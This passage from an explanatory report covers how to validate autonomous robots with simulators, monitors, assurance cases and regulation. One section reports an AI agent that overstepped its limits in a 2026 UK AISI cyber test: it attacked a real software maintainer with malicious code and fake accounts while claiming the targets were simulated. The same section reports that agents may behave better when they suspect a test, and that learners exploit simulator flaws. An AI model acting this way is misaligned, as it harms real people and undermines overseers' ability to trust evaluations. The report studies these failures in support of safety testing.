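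The monitor's benefit depends on why the robot fails. Suppose that in three of every four collisions the drifted robot detects the person but brakes too late, and in the fourth its camera misses them. A monitor using the same camera would miss them too, so if it prevented 90% of the late-braking collisions, the rate would fall from 4 to 1.3 in 10,000, which is still over the limit. A monitor with its own laser sensor that prevented 90% of all the collisions would reduce the rate to 0.4 in 10,000.

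The department acknowledges that the limit is difficult to set when safety depends on many factors at once. The monitor also uses computing power, makes the system more complicated and needs its own tests. If the monitor stops the robot unnecessarily in 1 of 50 encounters, there will be about 20 such stops a week, and people may walk into the stopped robot.

The monitor can also contribute to drift. If the robot records an emergency stop as an uneventful encounter because nobody was hurt, it will keep shortening its margin and rely increasingly on the monitor. The company should make the robot record each intervention as a near miss. Engineers could then also detect drift from a rise in interventions, such as from two a week to eight, while the monitor was still preventing collisions.

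### Learners that exploit the simulator

A system that learns in a simulator can learn the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator checks every 0.1 seconds whether a delivery robot has touched anyone. At three metres per second, the robot moves 30 centimetres between checks, so it may clip someone's trailing foot without the contact being recorded. If the learning software rewards fast deliveries and penalises only recorded contacts, the robot may learn to pass close behind people at full speed, which would lower its collision rate in simulation but raise it in reality.

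An ordinary simulator error affects a robot with fixed behaviour only if the robot happens to trigger it. A learning robot is more likely to trigger it, because its software tries many actions and repeats those that score well. An error that is rare during validation, when the robot behaves normally, can therefore become common after training.

Engineers can find out whether a robot has learned to rely on an error in its simulator by turning off its learning and testing it under conditions it did not train in. They might check for contact every 0.01 seconds, use a second simulator or repeat the manoeuvre on a track. If the robot does much worse, they should examine what it was doing before they conclude that the new test is at fault. Varying the simulator's settings during training makes it harder for the robot to rely on one particular error, but does not help with an error that is present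 under every setting.

Good results can also depend on a cue that exists only in tests. Suppose dummies on the company's track always step out beside blue marker posts. The robot may learn to keep a long margin near blue posts and a short one elsewhere. It would then pass every track test but brake late on the street. Removing the posts, or putting them where no dummy steps out, would reveal the problem.

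### AI agents that recognise a test

Some AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by choosing actions, such as running commands on a computer, and reading the results. These agents can also reason in words about whether their surroundings are real. If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the test underestimates the risk. For example, an agent might misbehave in 20% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 2% of the tests and 18% of the real tasks.

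An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs.

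In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describe the method:

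1. They took the record of the run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and had the usual software condense it into a summary.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented the responses to its actions.
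4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3% to 31%.

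These replays are good evidence that the model's answers to questions did not predict its actions. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 about the situation would have concluded that it would not attack. The replays also suggest that better information about the maintainer would not have prevented the attack. An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect, though the researchers tested it only in the summary, not in the original instructions, where such limits usually appear.

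The researchers found the same mismatch in five of the six other models they tested, but the result depended partly on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three of the seven models, including Mythos 5. They could not establish why the model's answers and actions differed. They suggest that its training may have worked less well for long, difficult tasks than for direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check this.

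The replays can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack on the real internet, because they all start from one unusual run, just before the attack, and the replayed world was simulated. The model may have noticed the simulation, in which case its claim that the targets were not real would have been correct. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested, which makes the result hard to interpret.

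Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have classed the attack as part of the exercise.

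Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this, because the model made that statement about real people. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much weaker evidence. Testers can compare runs with more and less realistic surroundings. If the behaviour changes, the result depends on the test, but if it stays the same, the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The institute is working on more realistic simulations so that it can compare models such as GPT-6 Astra more directly with the others.

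## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The delivery company now has stopping distances measured on a track, a list of failures, a simulated collision rate and a plan for monitoring the robot as it learns. The city council has to decide from this evidence whether to approve the simulator and, separately, whether to approve the robot.

### Accrediting the simulator and accepting the robot

Deciding whether a simulator's results are accurate enough to inform a particular decision (accreditation) is separate from deciding whether the robot's risk is tolerable (acceptance). Suppose the council has an independent engineer accredit the simulator and a committee of councillors decide whether to accept the robot. The engineer may accredit the simulator, and the committee may then reject the robot because its predicted collision rate is three times the permitted rate. The engineer may also refuse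 to accredit the simulator for icy pavements, while the committee accepts the robot on condition that it stays in its depot when there is ice.

The committee also has to weigh matters that simulation can't settle, such as whether cheaper deliveries justify any collisions. The engineer should leave these aside, because an engineer who wants to see the robot in service has a reason to tolerate a larger simulator error, and the committee might never notice. Councillors may also hear that the simulator is "accredited" and assume the robot is safe.

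American defence rules separate the roles in a similar way. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires any simulation that supports operational tests of AI-enabled systems to go through the department's accreditation procedures, including those in Manual 5000.102 for comparing simulations with live data. Test agencies run the tests and report the results, but a different official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether a programme may move to its next stage. For certification, the department recommends in its 2025 guidebook that the test team combine its evidence into a single argument. A "technical warrant holder" or another responsible party then makes the decision.

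### A short assurance case

Such an argument is called an assurance case. In one common form, engineers break a large claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and explain why the smaller claims together support the large one.

The company's large claim is that over a year of deliveries in the city, the robot will hit a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. Its argument is that the simulated collision rate is a fair guide to the real one if the simulated robot and people are close enough to real ones, and that the rate will last if the robot does not become more dangerous. Its case might look like this:

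| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's collision rate in simulation is low enough | 12 collisions in 300,000 random encounters | The simulator may leave out dangerous conditions |
| People step out suddenly as often in simulation as on the street (weakest step) | 2 sudden steps in 2,000 filmed encounters | The true frequency may be three times as high |
| Simulated people react to the robot as real people do | Agreement with known patterns of pedestrian behaviour | Most of the patterns come from people near cars |
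| The simulated robot stops where the real one does | 80 paired stops, with an average error shown to be under 0.5 metres | None of the stops was on ice |
| The robot's own computer and sensors are fast enough | 5,000 encounters on a test bench | The bench is cooler and drier than the street |
| Later versions are no more dangerous than the tested one | A minimum braking margin of one metre, and monthly retests | Pedestrians may change their habits |

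The simulated collision rate is 0.4 per 10,000 encounters, with a 95% upper limit of 0.65. The claim would therefore still hold if other errors raised the rate by about half, but the filmed encounters don't rule out a larger error. Two sudden steps in 2,000 encounters suggest a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the value used in the simulator, but the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 1,000. If nearly all collisions follow a sudden step, the real collision rate could be about three times the simulated one, and the claim could be false even if everything else in the table were true.

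More filming would help. If the company films 17,000 encounters and sees 17 sudden steps, the upper limit on their rate falls to 1.5 in 1,000. The collision rate could then be up to 0.65 × 1.5, or 0.97 per 10,000, which is just within the limit. Five slow robots with human minders, each filming 1,000 encounters a week, could collect this evidence in less than a month.

The company must also allow for the simulator's error in stopping distance. In the earlier example, adding 0.5 metres to every stop raised the collision rate by 40%. If the effects multiply, the rate could be as high as 0.65 × 1.5 × 1.4, or 1.36 per 10,000 encounters. Either error alone would leave the rate below the limit of 1, but together they could push it above. Running ten times as many simulated encounters would help. If the company found 120 collisions in 3 million encounters, the upper limit on the simulated rate would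 fall from 0.65 to 0.47, and the rate after allowing for both errors would be at most just under 1. A hundred computers could run these encounters in three and a half days.

Even then, the council can't call the result 95% certain, because it rests on three limits that each have up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. Nobody has quantified how realistically the simulated people react. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to calculate, especially when some steps rest on judgement. It also warns that cases for complex systems take a lot of time and can become hard to manage.

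The department would accept weaker evidence about the autonomous software if a validated runtime monitor is on board. This is reasonable because even a monitor that prevented only half of the robot's collisions would cut the rate from 1.36 to 0.68. But the monitor would then be the part that most needs checking, and the company would have to show that it works in the encounters that the main software handles badly. A high success rate in ordinary encounters would not be enough, because the main software already handles those.

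### What American defence rules ask for

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Much of it concerns who may see which data. Developers train a model on one dataset and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers, so both measure the trained model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth to themselves. It shares no examples with the others and includes some unlike anything in the training data. For the delivery robot, the fourth set might include a street market that the company's engineers have never seen.

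Because systems are expected to change, the manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often the models are trained, including during the tests themselves. The programme manager has to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after the system enters service. Testers must also support ways of monitoring the system in use, such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version.

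Simulation has a limited role. The Department of Defense says it may be needed to complement live data, and wants it especially for rare and dangerous conditions. Testers must also track which versions of hardware and software make up the simulation.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, which are used in some of the systems that are hardest to test. It covers adaptive algorithms but concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because that has the most mature test procedures. The robot's vision network would probably fall within its scope, but a braking rule learned through trial and reward would not. The department plans to extend the manual as procedures for the excluded methods mature.

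The 2025 guidebook is advice rather than a directive, and it covers more of a system's life. Its end-to-end process runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the software exists, engineers use a model of it to estimate what it would add to the mission.
2. They test single components in large batches of fast simulations, then groups of components, then the whole system.
3. They run the software in real time on the processor it will use in service.
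4. They add human operators, then put the real machine among simulated targets or threats.
5. They test the machine on a closed track, and afterwards in realistic exercises.
6. They combine the evidence into an assurance case, and keep checking in service that the models behind it still fit the world.

Engineers don't simply follow the listed steps in order, because they keep alternating between fast, rough tests and slow, accurate ones. The Department of Defense says that no single method can provide enough evidence, and that simulation should not replace live testing. It concedes that the process is complicated and needs a lot of staff, time and equipment, but expects it to save money by avoiding later repairs. That seems plausible, though the guidebook gives no figures.

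### Rules for automated driving

Carmakers face two other systems. In one, an authority approves a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and in the other, makers certify their own vehicles against national standards. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, one for each system. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as built around a safety case, an assurance case about safety.

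Neither set of rules automatically applied to carmakers in early December 2026, although news reports in June had announced their adoption. The first, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties as a draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Countries may put the second, Global Technical Regulation 26, into their own law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada, for example, to update its standards over the coming years.

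According to *ADS* (2026), a page from the vehicle-rule tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal for the global regulation required makers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It also required them to run a safety management system and report on their vehicles after sale. A proposed amendment of 10 June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make them document the coverage and limits of each set of simulation tools. This is similar to attaching a validity range to each model.

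The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. They set out five properties to assess in a maker's simulation tools: what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, whether the people using them are competent, and whether the tools suit their purpose. The company's 80 paired stops would be evidence of accuracy, but the lack of stops on ice would count against the simulator's suitability for a city with cold winters.

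The European and UN approaches overlap, partly because the European Commission helped to write the UN text. In April 2026 the Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors should confirm a maker's claims, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Assessors could choose scenarios with the maker's safety case in mind and run them in simulation, if the tools can represent them. An assessor who uses the maker's own simulator can catch a false report of a test result, but will repeat any error in the simulator. A few confirmatory tests on a track would be stronger evidence.

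How good a simulator must be before it can replace a physical test is still an open question in the UN's other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a workshop on the subject lists unresolved issues including credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the qualifications authorities would need. These qualifications matter because an authority that can't judge a simulator has to rely on the maker's assessment of it.

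The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. The rules are also of little direct use to the delivery company, because the global regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles. *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that expert groups listed delivery robots among the machines that may need a new category. The council would have to write its own conditions, though it could borrow the requirements for a safety case and for reporting after approval.

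### What developers and researchers do

Official rules describe what people should do, but there is much less information about what they actually do, and some of it is old. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) report a survey of developers conducted between April and June 2019. They asked whether the developers had specifically verified and validated their system's autonomous functions. Of the 32 who answered, 56% said yes, 22% said no and 22% said the question did not apply.

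With 32 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% runs from about 39% to 72%. That assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to paper authors. Of the 110 people who got past the opening questions, most had stopped or skipped ahead before this question. A "no" is also ambiguous, because a developer may have tested the autonomous functions along with the rest of the system instead of separately.

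More worryingly, 45% of 97 respondents said that a failure of their system could be catastrophic or hazardous, while only 24% of the 41 who answered a question on certification said that their system had gone through it. Different people answered the two questions, so the figures don't show that dangerous systems went uncertified. Developers most often named simulation as their method for checking autonomous functions, just ahead of unit and integration testing.

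The survey provides very little evidence about adaptive systems, because only 3% of the 58 autonomous components that respondents described (about two) used learning in operation. The space industry supplied 40% of respondents and the car industry 9%. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey, and the results may be quite different, since only 12% of the components in 2019 used any machine learning.

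Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz reviewed the published methods in 2022 in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. Their search found 10,735 studies, and they kept the 195 that tested whole systems and gave some evidence that the method worked. Even among these, they found very limited evidence that the methods worked in industry. Many papers had no rigorous measure of how well their method performed, and most of the others used general measures such as the number of failures found. That number can be misleading because a program can find many failures that are nearly all alike, as the earlier comparison of search methods showed.

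Companies often keep their methods secret, so industry may be using the research even if it hasn't published evidence of doing so. But the council can't rely on evidence it hasn't seen. If the delivery company cites a published method, the council should ask whether anyone has tried the method on a real product, and whether it found faults that engineers had planted.

### How much simulation can carry

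In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) say the only feasible way to judge a whole autonomous system is through simulation and testing, by running it in many situations and checking what it does. They argue that an autonomous system and its surroundings are too complicated to prove properties of the design from detailed models, as engineers do for aircraft and trains, or to list every hazard at the design stage. They add that systems built entirely on machine learning have no rigorous validation techniques of their own.

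Ruling out the alternatives does not show that the remaining method is good enough. The Department of Defense warns that people may rely too much on simulation and then meet unexpected problems in the real world. Simulators contain simplifying assumptions, and there is often too little good data to build them from. But elsewhere in its guidebook, the department presents simulation as a way to address all operating conditions and edge cases. The warning is sounder, because a simulator can only represent conditions that somebody has modelled.

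Sifakis and Harel accept much of this, but they reject treating a low accident rate per simulated mile as a near guarantee of safety. Some simulated miles are far more informative than others, and nobody has explained how simulated miles relate to real ones. They also see no clear equivalent of code coverage for autonomous systems. They add that many driving simulators come from computer games, which produce realistic pictures but don't describe a situation in terms that a program can check against traffic rules.

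They propose making simulation more rigorous. Engineers would define which situations count as equivalent, so that one test could stand for many. For example, situations in which three cars follow each other in a lane might count as equivalent as long as the cars' speeds and distances are similar. This would greatly reduce the number of tests, but like situation coverage it relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which may stop holding when a robot learns.

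Sifakis and Harel also doubt that simulation will give the level of confidence that people expect of aircraft, about one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A million computers running in real time could simulate that many hours in 125 days, so the obstacle is showing that a simulated hour is as demanding as a real one. They therefore suggest that people should probably limit their ambitions for full autonomy and divide the work between humans and machines.

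Live tests can also miss rare cases. Suppose the robot meets two people carrying a sheet of glass once in 100,000 encounters. The simulator will include this case only if someone thinks of it, and a live trial of 1,000 encounters has a 1% chance of including it. Only long service, with careful reporting of near misses, is likely to reveal such a case.

Live tests are much better at showing that a simulator is wrong. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot will pass within 30 centimetres of a person twice in 1,000 encounters, and a live trial of 1,000 encounters produces nine such passes. If the simulator were right, the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 4,000. The trial is far too short to measure the collision rate, but this result is enough for the council to stop trusting the simulator's estimate of it.

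Both sides accept simulation. Sifakis and Harel defend it together with testing, and the department uses it for most of its early work. They differ more on what to do where no live data exist. Where the council has no live data on the delivery robot, it could reasonably treat a simulated pass differently from a simulated failure. If the robot fails on simulated ice, keeping it indoors on icy days delays a few parcels, even if the simulator was wrong. If it passes, but nobody has compared the simulator with real ice, sending it out could injure someone.

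### Signs of a weak approval

Someone who reads an approval without access to the simulator can still look for warning signs:

- The accreditation names no decision, or names a different one from the decision in hand.
- The company quotes a total, such as ten million simulated miles, without saying how it chose the situations.
- The developers saw every test scenario in advance. Sifakis and Harel would accept companies certifying their own systems only as a temporary measure.
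- The report gives an average error for the simulator but doesn't list the conditions that lack live data.
- The case for accuracy rests on finding "no significant difference" in a handful of trials.
- The engineers discarded some runs as unrealistic, and wrote the rules for doing so after seeing the results.
- The approval doesn't identify the software version that the engineers tested, or say which changes would require a new test.
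- Each error is small enough alone, but nobody has added them up.
- Nobody can name the weakest step, or describe a live result that would have led them to refuse approval.
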